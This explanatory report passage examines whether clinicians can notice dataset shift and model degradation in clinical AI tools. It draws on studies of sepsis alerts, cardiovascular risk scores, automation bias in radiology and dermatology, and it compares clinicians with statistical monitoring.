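Software that drafts clinical notes or suggests codes could affect other models in the same way as the search menus that Stewart and colleagues examined. If it listed more diagnoses than doctors used to write down, or used different terms, then models that read the notes or codes would receive different inputs for the same patients. This is an inference from the older cases, not a measured effect. A doctor who signs a draft can check it against what her patient told her, but she can't tell from one accurate note whether the hospital's notes as a whole now mention kidney disease twice as often.

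A vendor may also change the model while the data stay the same. This isn't strictly dataset shift, but it could look identical on the ward, because in both cases a familiar kind of patient gets an unfamiliar score. Clinicians would have no new machine, menu or code to report, and the hospital's software staff would have nothing to report either if the vendor had not announced the update. The hospital could still tell the two apart by saving the inputs and scores of a few hundred past patients and regularly running those inputs through the model again. If a model with fixed settings gives a different score for the same inputs, someone has changed the model.

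## Can clinicians recognise when patients, diseases or treatments have changed?

The case for relying on clinicians is strongest when a new disease or an unfamiliar group of patients appears, because clinicians often see the change before it shows up clearly in a hospital's database. Doctors were treating people with COVID-19 before the disease had its own diagnosis code, and Michigan paused its sepsis alerts within weeks of its first COVID-19 patient because nurses complained. Clinicians are much worse at noticing gradual changes, and they may not think of changes in their own habits as relevant to a model.

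### What clinicians learn first

Patients tell clinicians things that never reach a model. Finlayson and colleagues cite the "Angelina Jolie effect", in which publicity about the actress led more people to refer themselves for genetic testing for breast cancer. Staff at a genetics clinic could learn the reason from the first few newcomers, while the booking system would show only a rise in appointments. A model trained on patients whom doctors had referred because of a worrying family history would probably overestimate the newcomers' risk, unless family history was one of its inputs. Finlayson and colleagues also mention e-cigarettes, which helped smokers to quit in a trial and could make models that predict who will quit less accurate. Many patients buy e-cigarettes themselves, so a doctor may find out only by asking.

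Doctors also know what time of year it is, but some models don't use the date. Seasonal illness causes a prevalence shift every year. If developers train a model on a full year of patients but leave out the date, its estimate of the chance that someone with a fever and a cough has influenza will be too low in January and too high in July. A doctor who knows that the model doesn't use the date can predict these errors without following up any patients.

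The letter's example of a missed epidemic is Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels in the United States. It relied too heavily on the usual seasonal pattern and missed the H1N1 (swine flu) pandemic. Doctors treating influenza out of season had evidence that the estimates were wrong. It also overestimated influenza more and more over the years, which nobody could have seen from one clinic because the estimates were national.

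In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report patients unlike those they usually see, such as visitors from another country, so that the committee can check whether anyone has evaluated the model on such people. A doctor can easily notice such a patient and may know why the model is likely to be wrong. For example, a fever in someone who has just arrived from a region with malaria has different likely causes, and a sepsis score with no field for travel can't account for that.

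A visitor also has no earlier records at the hospital, so her score could be too low until someone enters the codes for her long-standing illnesses, even if the model works well for people from her country. The committee may take days to reply to the doctor's report, but a sepsis alert concerns the next few hours, so the doctor would have to decide for herself how much weight to give the score. The report would mainly help later patients.

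None of these examples in the letter describes a clinician warning that a model was affected. The nurses at Michigan came closest, but they reported the number of alerts.

### A slow change in the mix of patients

In the letter's example of a hospital merger, an urban hospital acquires primary care practices in a rural area, which may change its mix of inpatients. Staff will know about the merger, but the committee can also learn of it from the managers who arranged it. Clinicians might be able to tell the committee whether the patients on the wards have changed, but this is hard to judge without counting.

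Suppose a hospital merger raises the share of rural patients from 10% to 15%. A doctor who admits 20 patients a month would see an average of three rural patients a month instead of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise with a conventional statistical test, she would need to compare about 680 patients from before the merger with 680 from after it, which would take nearly three years of her admissions for each group.

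### A rheumatoid arthritis model at two hospitals

Even when clinicians know that two groups of patients differ, they can't easily tell how much this will affect a model. Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues built a model to predict whether a patient's rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints, would be under control at the next visit (*Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data*, 2019). They trained it at a university hospital in San Francisco and also tested it at a safety-net hospital in the same city, one that serves many patients with little or no insurance.

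| | University hospital | Safety-net hospital |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 51% | 12% |
| Patients prescribed a biologic (a newer class of drug) | 63% | 29% |
| Typical time between visits | 100 days | 180 days |
| Record software | Epic | eClinicalWorks |
| Model's AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.96) | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.83) |

A rheumatologist who had worked at both hospitals could have known about every difference in the table except the last. She would have had good reason to ask for a local test before anyone relied on the model. But she couldn't have predicted how much the model's performance would drop, or said which differences caused it. Norgeot and colleagues couldn't separate the causes either, because they had too few patients to match the two groups.

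One possible cause is how the model handled time. Norgeot and colleagues divided each patient's recent history into 120-day windows and entered a zero for any missing measurement. They acknowledge that a zero looks more like a healthy patient's value than a sick patient's. Patients who came every 180 days would have left more windows empty than patients who came every 100 days, so the model may have treated infrequent visits as a sign of good health. Norgeot and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a doctor could hardly have thought of it without knowing how they had prepared the data.

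Retraining, the letter's usual remedy, didn't help. A model trained only on 125 safety-net patients had an AUROC of 0.62, and adjusting the original model to those patients left its AUROC at 0.74. The study compares two hospitals rather than two periods, and neither clinic was using the model. If doctors had been using it, they would have been unusually well placed to check its forecasts, because rheumatologists score the patient's joints at the visit each forecast is for, though they would have had to wait about six months for each result.

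Doctors who use a model in a new setting also have no earlier results from that setting to compare with. Finlayson and colleagues cite CC-Cruiser, a program for diagnosing childhood cataracts, whose accuracy was above 98% in a pilot study but below 89% in a trial at several Chinese hospitals. An eye doctor who examined every child herself could notice that the program was wrong in more than one case in ten, but she would recognise this as a decline only if she knew the pilot figure.

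### Changes that clinicians make themselves

The timing of visits and tests carries information in most hospital data. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) used records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to examine how well 272 laboratory tests predicted three-year survival. For 233 of the tests (86%), whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival. Among the 174 tests whose result or timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, the timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 (68%). Finlayson and colleagues give the figure for this comparison as "up to 86%", which seems to confuse the two findings.

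An abnormal white blood cell count can indicate infection or other serious illness. Yet patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients whose count at 4 p.m. was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Agniel and colleagues attribute this to doctors generally seeing only sick patients in the middle of the night.

A change in ward routine can also change a model's inputs. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals commonly collect blood in the early morning so the results are ready for the doctors' round three or four hours later. If a ward moved its round from 8 a.m. to 10 a.m., it might also move blood collection from 4 a.m. to 6 a.m., and a model that used the hour of collection would receive a different input for the same patients. The ward's nurses would all know about the new schedule but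 would have no reason to connect it with a model.

Newer models can still learn from doctors' test-ordering habits. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model based on 39 laboratory measurements and acknowledges that the model still has partial access to the pattern of which tests were ordered.

A new order set, a group of tests that a doctor requests in one step, can change a model's inputs overnight. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of these have sepsis, compared with 40 of the other 800. A model that uses only whether the test was ordered learns a sepsis risk of 30% for tested patients and 5% for the rest. If a new order set then includes lactate for everyone, the model gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 30% and predicts 300 cases when there are still 100. If the alert threshold is 20%, every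 patient triggers an alert, and nurses will soon complain about the number of alerts.

A campaign against unnecessary tests could have the opposite effect. If doctors now order lactate only for the 100 patients who worry them most, and 50 of them have sepsis, the model still estimates their risk at 30% when it should be 50%. The number of alerts halves, and staff are unlikely to complain about that. Real models also use the test result and many other inputs, so the effects would usually be smaller and harder to see. The doctors who designed the order set or the campaign know what they changed and when, so they are a better source of warnings than the staff who receive the scores.

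Clinicians can also help before a model is in use. In *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) point out that staff typically X-ray severely ill COVID-19 patients lying down and healthier ones standing up. A model can therefore learn to judge severity from the patient's position. Huang and colleagues think an imaging specialist on the development team might have anticipated the problem.

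Sometimes a clinician's habit, such as marking a lesion with a surgical pen, is visible in the image. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without pen marks, then ran a classifier approved for the European market on the images. Its specificity fell from 84.1% without marks to 45.8% with them. This is a drop of 38 percentage points, so the "up to 40%" in the supplement to the letter means percentage points.

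| | Harmless moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Melanomas correctly flagged (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| No pen marks | 17 | 22 |
| Pen marks | 58 | 23 |
| Pen marks cropped out of the image | 3 | 23 |

Winkler and colleagues suggest that many melanomas in the training images had pen marks, so the classifier may have learned to associate the marks with cancer. A dermatologist knows about the marks because she draws them. But if she mainly marks moles that already worry her, a high score will match her suspicion. The letter advises clinicians to look for predictions that conflict with their judgment, but this error would make such conflicts less frequent.

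### New treatments and cardiovascular risk scores

Doctors can sometimes predict how a new treatment will affect a model. Huang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts deaths from COVID-19. Its developers trained it on data from before vaccination, so it greatly overestimates the risk once most people have had the vaccine. Any doctor who knew when the developers had collected their data could have expected this.

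Cardiovascular risk in England changed much more slowly. General practitioners there use the QRISK score to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, and they offer statins, which lower cholesterol, when that risk reaches 10%. In *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020) studied how well such a score stays accurate over time, using the records of 3.86 million patients with no earlier cardiovascular disease or statin prescription. They fitted a model with QRISK3's inputs to patients who entered the study before 2010 and used it to predict the five-year risk of patients who entered later.

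The model substantially overestimated the later patients' risk. These patients were younger and generally healthier, but the model already accounted for age and health, so the same inputs had come to indicate a lower risk, which is concept shift. When Pate and colleagues allowed risk to vary with calendar time, the average prediction fell from 1.28% to 0.83% for women and from 1.91% to 1.27% for men.

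A general practitioner could hardly have noticed this from her own patients. If she had 1,000 such men, the original model would predict about 19 cases of cardiovascular disease in five years and the adjusted one about 13, a difference of roughly one case a year. Even if the original model were right, 13 or fewer cases would occur by chance about one time in ten. She might have read that heart disease was becoming less common, but she could not have worked out from this how far off the model was. *Effect of secular trends on age-related trajectories of cardiovascular risk factors*, a study of British civil servants between 1985 and 2009, found strong but uneven trends in obesity, blood pressure and blood fats. It recommended regularly checking how risk scores weigh these factors.

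Finlayson and colleagues attribute the drift in Pate's study to statins, but Pate and colleagues concluded that statins could not explain it. Nobody in the study was taking a statin at the start, and only 1% to 2% of people began one each year. Even at the higher rate, an average of about 5% of people would have been on statins over the five years. If statins cut these people's risk by a quarter, they would have prevented little more than 1% of cases. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because people at high risk are more likely to start treatment, but the predictions had fallen by about a third. When Pate and colleagues adjusted for statin use, the fall was still 33% for both women and men. They did not identify the cause, but suggested other drugs, changes in recording and healthier lifestyles as possibilities.

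Whether to lower the scores depends on why heart disease has become less common. If the reasons are unrelated to treatment, the scores should come down, or doctors will prescribe statins to people who don't need them. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), an earlier study by Pate's group, found that allowing for the trend moved 56% of patients in a 2016 cohort below the 10% threshold, though this is presumably 56% of those who had been above it. But if statins caused the fall, lowering the scores would be a mistake, because doctors would withhold the drug that was keeping the risk low.

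### When a correct warning looks false

The same problem is worse when a model's own warnings lead to treatment. Suppose 100 hospital patients each have a 50% risk of septic shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis), and early treatment prevents 60% of cases. Staff treat these patients early only if they get an alert, and the alert threshold is a predicted risk of 30%.

| | Before the model | Model in use | After retraining |
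|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | None | 50% | 20% |
| Alert and early treatment | No | Yes | No |
| Patients who go into shock | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| How it looks to staff | No alerts to judge | 80 of 100 alerts seem false | The model misses 50 patients |

While the model is in use, its predictions are correct, but 80 of the 100 alerts seem false because the patients do not go into shock. Fifty of these patients would have been fine anyway, and early treatment prevented shock in the other 30. The nurse can't tell the two groups apart, so she may well report that most alerts are false. The committee's data will seem to confirm this, because the positive predictive value is only 20%, while the model predicted 50%.

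If the committee retrains the model on these patients, the new version predicts a 20% risk from their readings. This is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, staff no longer treat the patients early, and 50 of them go into shock. Clinicians who now report that the model misses very sick patients are right. If the committee then retrains the model on the untreated patients, the model predicts a 50% risk again, and the cycle repeats.

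Pate and colleagues describe a similar problem in developing models, called treatment drop-in. Some patients in the training data start treatment after the date of the prediction, so an ordinary model underestimates the risk they would have faced without it. Doctors need to know that untreated risk when deciding whether to treat. The letter recommends handling new treatments by retraining the model on data from after they were adopted, but this can make the error worse if the model is used to decide who gets the treatment.

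Pate and colleagues used a marginal structural model to estimate the risk if nobody had started treatment. It weights patients so that, in the weighted data, starting treatment no longer depends on how their measured health changed during follow-up. The correction was small in their study because few people started statins. For men, the average predicted risk rose from 1.91% to 1.94% before adjusting for the trend over time. The correction would be much larger on a ward that treats every flagged patient, but the method would not work there because it needs similar patients who went untreated.

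Clinicians can help by recording whether they acted on each alert and whether they would have given the treatment anyway. This would at least stop the committee from counting every patient who did well as a false alarm. A hospital that ran the model silently before launch also has outcomes for patients whose clinicians saw no alerts. Those outcomes become less useful as patients and treatments change, and the hospital can't collect more while its staff act on every alert.

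## Do clinicians notice when a model has become unreliable?

Clinicians often reject a single piece of bad advice, but there is little experimental evidence that they would notice a model becoming less reliable. The British and Swiss breast-screening studies couldn't test this because the radiologists never saw the AI's output. Experimenters can deliberately show people wrong advice and record how they respond, but in real dataset shift, a familiar model gets worse while people are using it. No published experiment with clinicians appears to have reproduced this, although some non-clinical experiments come fairly close.

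### One bad output or a changed model

A doctor can reject a wrong output without realising that the model has changed. If she rejects 70% of a model's wrong outputs and 10% of its correct ones, a dataset shift that raises the share of wrong outputs from 10% to 20% would raise the share of outputs she rejects only from 16% to 22%.

| Per 100 outputs | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
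| Wrong outputs she rejects | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong outputs she accepts | 3 | 6 |
| Correct outputs she rejects | 9 | 8 |
| All outputs she rejects | 16 | 22 |

The doctor now accepts twice as many errors, but the only change she can see is that she disagrees with six more outputs per 100. Conversely, a doctor who is told that a model has become unreliable can stop using it, even if she couldn't have identified its wrong outputs herself.

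*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* gives some evidence that judging a system's reliability and catching its individual errors are separate abilities. In a non-clinical task, people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one but rejected wrong advice about equally often from both. This is mildly encouraging for the detection of shift, because people's trust reflected the system's quality, but most clinical experiments measure only what people do with individual outputs.

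### A biased model for respiratory failure

Jabbour and colleagues published one of the larger clinical experiments in JAMA in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

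According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it, three of them using predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also received explanations in the form of heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that influenced the prediction. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%.

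| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without heatmaps, the biased predictions caused about one extra wrong diagnosis in every nine. If these effects held in practice, a model without heatmaps would do more harm than good once more than about 20% of its predictions were biased in this way (2.9 / 14.2). With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%.

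The heatmaps should have exposed the fault. For patients over 80, they highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Another biased model's heatmaps highlighted body fat as a reason to suspect heart failure. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both what heatmaps are meant to convey and what each one shows. Someone who takes the colours as general evidence that the model has examined the X-ray may even find them reassuring.

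The experiment resembles dataset shift in that the biased models had learned a shortcut, much as the hip-fracture and pneumonia models had learned to recognise scanners and hospitals. But the bias was there from the start, so clinicians had no change to notice, and three biased predictions gave each of them little chance to spot a pattern. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which doesn't measure how many participants grew suspicious of the model but followed it anyway.

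### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Doctors do seem to recognise that some individual recommendations are wrong. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive-care doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulation suite. In each scenario, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. An invented AI then recommended doses, some deliberately unsafe, with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could keep or change the original choice.

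The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but from the safe ones by only 0.04, so they evidently didn't just follow the AI. The results for fluid were less reassuring, because the doctors' final rates were about as close to the unsafe recommendations (155 ml an hour away) as to the safe ones (171 ml an hour away).

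Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The doctors looked at each explanation 94 times on average in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, but in a study this small, that difference could be due to chance. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not correlate with how often they had looked at the explanations. A hospital that asks its doctors whether an explanation helps them catch errors may therefore get a misleading answer.

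An unsafe dose is also easier to notice than most effects of dataset shift. An intensive-care doctor knows roughly what dose a patient needs and has already chosen one before seeing the AI's. But when a missing diagnosis code makes a sepsis score too low, few nurses will have worked out their own percentage to compare it with.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Errors of omission are harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to question. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, published in Radiology in July 2026. Ten mammogram readers reviewed 60 cases, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the program had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked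 alone and 39% with the AI, or about ten cancers detected compared with five or six.

This is an especially harmful form of automation bias. The readers' eye movements changed much less than their results. When they used the AI on these cases, their gaze settled slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). They may have looked at the images almost as thoroughly as they did without the AI but taken the lack of a mark as a reason to dismiss what they saw.

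The readers treated false marks quite differently. Of 14 cases without cancer that the AI had marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI, compared with 21% alone. The suspicion score shown with each mark may have helped. In one normal mammogram, the AI made three marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged something suspicious when working alone, but only two did so after seeing these low scores.

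The study is a small pilot, and every reader used the AI in the second round, so the AI may not account for the whole difference. The program was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far too often for clinical use. It made these errors from the beginning, so the readers had no decline to detect.

Still, the result matters for detecting a decline, because automation bias leads radiologists, who are best placed to notice the AI's misses, to overlook some of them. In the invented screening example, a fall in the AI's scores raised the number of unflagged cancers that a radiologist could find in a year from 8 to 16. If she found only 39% of them, she would find about three a year before the fall and six after it.

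### X-rays that no patient had

Radiologists can also fail to notice a change in the images themselves. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) describes an experiment in which 17 radiologists from six countries reviewed 154 X-rays, half of which the AI model GPT-4o had generated. Before being told, only seven realised that some of the images were synthetic.

The researchers then explained the purpose of the study and asked the radiologists to sort the images into real and synthetic. They were right 75% of the time, and 70% of the time on a separate set of chest X-rays with fakes made by a different program. Guessing would have given 50%. The synthetic images had recognisable flaws, such as unusually smooth bones, even grain and too much symmetry between left and right. Many of the radiologists could evidently detect these flaws once they looked for them.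 These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier one, though, because noticing that a set contains fakes is a different task from classifying each image.

This study tests only whether radiologists notice a change in the inputs, since no clinical model was advising them. The change was also far more drastic than a new scanner or a software upgrade would produce. But the radiologists were reading an unfamiliar set of images, while at work they would know what their own hospital's X-rays usually looked like.

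### When people face cases the model has not learned

Two experiments from 2021 tested dataset shift more directly, though with non-clinical tasks. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how much people rely on a model under covariate shift. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, report that people in that study relied on the model more for unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate, and call the result surprising.

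Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found more mixed results. They recruited 1,296 people online for each of three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or what someone's profession was, based on a short biography. The researchers trained the models only on defendants older than their mid-twenties, or only on longer biographies. Each participant judged ten cases like those the model was trained on and ten that differed, either younger defendants or shorter biographies.

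| Task | Familiar cases: people alone | Familiar cases: model alone | Unfamiliar cases: people alone | Unfamiliar cases: model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the release task, people agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions when the defendants were unlike those in its training data. The same drop occurred among participants who never saw the model's predictions, so at least part of it was not due to people detecting that the model was unreliable. People's own guesses about young defendants matched the model's mistakes less often. Participants who saw the predictions for these defendants agreed with more of the wrong ones than those who worked without AI.

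In the profession task, people who saw the model's predictions accepted wrong ones about as often for unfamiliar biographies as for familiar ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the model because short biographies left them unsure of their own answers. If so, they were wrong to doubt themselves, since people working alone did better on short biographies than on long ones. On unfamiliar cases, people working with the model did not do significantly better than the model alone in any of the three tasks.

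Self-doubt could have the same effect on a doctor. In early 2020, patients with COVID-19 were unlike those in the models' training data and also unfamiliar to the clinicians treating them. A doctor who didn't trust her own judgment might have relied on a model's score just when it was less reliable. She is in a better position when the change is a new scanner. The Scottish readers found images from the upgraded machines no harder to read than before, so they could have compared Mia's flags with their own confident judgments. Expertise should therefore help most when a case is familiar to the clinician but unlike the model's training data.

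*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who get little feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. Many clinicians may do the same, because they often learn a patient's outcome late or not at all. Judging a model this way would reveal a shift that made it wrong about easy cases, but would miss one that affected only difficult cases, which are usually the ones where doctors want help.

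People do better when they can examine many outputs together. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to study a model that detects abusive comments and write keyword rules for when to trust it. The workers could search for a word and see how the model classified the comments containing it. Their rules raised the share of flagged comments that were really abusive, even for a model trained on a different kind of data. That model still did worse than keyword rules without AI. A nurse who receives a sepsis model's alerts one at a time cannot examine its outputs this way.

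Lai and colleagues also report anecdotally that they once ran a version of their model on a Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. Each false flag made work for the moderators, much as false alerts did for the nurses at Michigan.

### A model that gets worse partway through

The experiment most similar to a sudden harmful shift used chess. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from 100 people who each made 30 decisions about chess moves with AI advice. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision.

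| Decisions | Quality of the AI's advice | People's final choices that were good moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 32.8% |

The bad advice must have caused this collapse, because the moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no similar drop. For the first five decisions after the change, people did hardly better than the AI. They then recovered a little, which suggests that some had begun to discount the advice. But of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough to compare, only four regained at least 90% of their previous level in the last five decisions.

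A fall from 80% to 20% is much larger than most of the shifts researchers have measured in clinical models. The sepsis model's users at Michigan, for instance, might have had to notice its positive predictive value falling from 12% to 8%. If people follow a model for at least five decisions after most of its advice has turned bad, they will probably take much longer to react to a decline as small as Michigan's. The chess results also don't show what the players had noticed, because someone can suspect the advice and still follow it for lack of a better idea.

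*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for comparing people's trust in a machine with the trust it deserves, recorded 25 occasions when the machine deteriorated. In 16 of them, measured human trust did not change, for experts as well as non-experts. The measure covered only the step immediately after each deterioration, so it would have missed people who took longer to react.

In one experiment in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, participants classified ships with help from an automated system that was right either 90% or 60% of the time for the first 40 decisions. Its accuracy then changed to 75%, and nobody told them. A clinical version could have radiologists read a few hundred scans with an AI that became less accurate partway through. The researchers would have to ask the radiologists at intervals how reliable they thought the AI was, because diagnostic accuracy alone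 can't distinguish radiologists who didn't notice the change from those who noticed but couldn't make a better diagnosis themselves.

### How far expertise helps

In some studies, professionals resist bad advice better than non-experts do. Liu's reanalysis includes an experiment in which non-experts made judgments about art and one in which professionals averaging 15.5 years of dermatology experience judged skin conditions. Both groups gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The advice was wrong in 5 of the 24 cases.

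| | Art (244 non-experts) | Dermatology (223 professionals) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after seeing wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | 30.6% | 10.0% |

The professionals lost 7 percentage points to wrong advice, while the non-experts lost 17. The professionals seldom changed their minds even when the AI was right and they were wrong (last row), which may explain the difference. Someone who usually keeps to her first answer is fairly safe from a failing model, but this doesn't mean she can tell that it is failing. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what expertise contributes.

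Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that years of clinical experience made almost no difference to how closely doctors followed AI advice. They showed 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each and asked for doses of fluid and vasopressor. AI advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, or 85 ml when it came with an explanation.

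Nagendran and colleagues also cite two studies with different results. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. In the other, bad advice on radiology cases affected even specialists, but they rejected it considerably more often than doctors from other fields did. Skill in the particular task may therefore matter more than years in medicine. All 86 of the intensive-care doctors worked in the relevant specialty, which would explain why experience made so little difference among them.

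If regular use of a model makes clinicians less practised at reading scans or judging patients unaided, they lose the expertise they need to see that the model is wrong. The problem would grow worse as the model became more dependable, because clinicians would have fewer reasons to practise. None of these experiments ran long enough to test for this loss of skill, so it remains a plausible but unmeasured risk.

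Teaching people to judge their own performance better may not be enough either. In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice. A tutorial reduced the error in self-assessment by about a third among those who had misjudged their performance. But it made no clear difference to how well people did when the advice was wrong. A tutorial aimed at the particular model's weaknesses might work better.

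### What short experiments leave out

Clinicians could do better at work than in these studies. They can re-examine a patient an hour later, ask a colleague, and sometimes learn the patient's outcome. Nagendran and colleagues note that their simulation lacked the first two. Someone who uses the same model every day for a year also has far more experience of how it behaves than a participant who sees six of its predictions.

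Colleagues could make a large difference, because only one person has to notice a problem and tell the others. If each radiologist in a department of five independently had a 7-in-17 chance of noticing the synthetic X-rays, at least one would notice about 93% of the time (1 − (10/17)⁵). The real chance is probably lower, because colleagues share training and blind spots. The one who noticed would also have to speak up, and the others would have to believe her. In the 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues, information about what other doctors had prescribed shifted fluid doses by 70 ml an hour. The AI's advice shifted them somewhat more, though the two sources recommended different doses.

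A doctor who has used a model for a year knows its usual mistakes and may spot a new kind, but if it has been right nearly every time, she may have stopped checking. Patient outcomes help doctors notice that a model has become unreliable only where those outcomes are clear and arrive reasonably soon, as they might in a rheumatology clinic but often don't in breast screening.

In some ways, experiments also make wrong advice easier to notice than it would be on a ward. Wrong advice is much more common in them, making up half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's study and nearly half in the mammogram study. Participants know that their decisions are being studied, and they have no other patients waiting. These conditions should make people more suspicious of the AI, but many still followed it. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiments underestimate or overestimate how well clinicians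 would do in practice.

People respond to warnings that a model may be unreliable. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), software compared new inputs with a health model's training data, and participants in an online study saw the resulting confidence score beside each prediction. They considered predictions with low scores less trustworthy and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. However, the participants were potential users of health apps saying what they would do, not clinicians treating patients. They also didn't have to detect the shift themselves, because the software did it.

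## How do clinicians compare with statistical monitoring?

Statistical monitoring can detect a moderate or gradual change much sooner than a clinician, because it uses data from every patient in a hospital while each clinician sees only a few. But clinicians often know what is about to change, why it changed and whether it matters to patients, which is information a monitor doesn't have. Researchers don't seem to have compared the two on the same dataset shift, so this comparison is based on arithmetic and on experiments that tested only monitors.

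### How many cases it takes to detect a decline

Suppose 30% of a model's alerts used to be correct and the share has fallen to 20%. If p₀ is the old share and p₁ the new one, the number of alerts needed to detect the fall is

n = ([1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₀ − p₁))²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting both apparent rises and falls. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Here n = ((0.898 + 0.336) / 0.1)², or about 153.

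A clinician who sees five alerts a week and learns how each one turned out would need about 31 weeks to see enough alerts. A hospital with 50 alerts a day would have enough after just over three days, plus the time it takes to learn the outcomes.

| Fall in positive predictive value | Alerts with known outcomes | Time at five alerts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 5% | 19 | 4 weeks |
| 30% to 20% | 153 | 31 weeks |
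| 12% to 8% (possible at Michigan in 2020) | about 470 | 94 weeks |
| 30% to 25% | about 640 | 128 weeks |

Detecting a large or sudden failure takes far fewer cases. If a fault made every alert wrong, eleven alerts would be enough to detect it, because a model whose alerts are normally right 30% of the time would get eleven in a row wrong only about 2% of the time.

The formula assumes that the old share is known exactly, the alerts are independent, the fall happened all at once, and the test is run only once. A clinician usually faces less favorable conditions. If she had to estimate the old share from her own past alerts, she would need about 294 alerts from before the fall and 294 from after it, and each set would take more than a year to collect. Checking every week instead of once would also make false alarms more likely, both for her and for a statistical monitor.

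Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65% takes fewer patients, about 63, but all of them must have the condition. The model would miss about 22 of them instead of 13. Missed patients trigger no alert, so a nurse who followed up every alert would never find them. If one patient in ten has the condition, someone would have to check about 630 patients to find the 63.

### How monitors work

The formula needs labels, meaning verified answers such as a diagnosis a doctor has confirmed. Guan and colleagues distinguish monitors that track accuracy, which need labels, from those that compare only the model's inputs or outputs over time, which don't.

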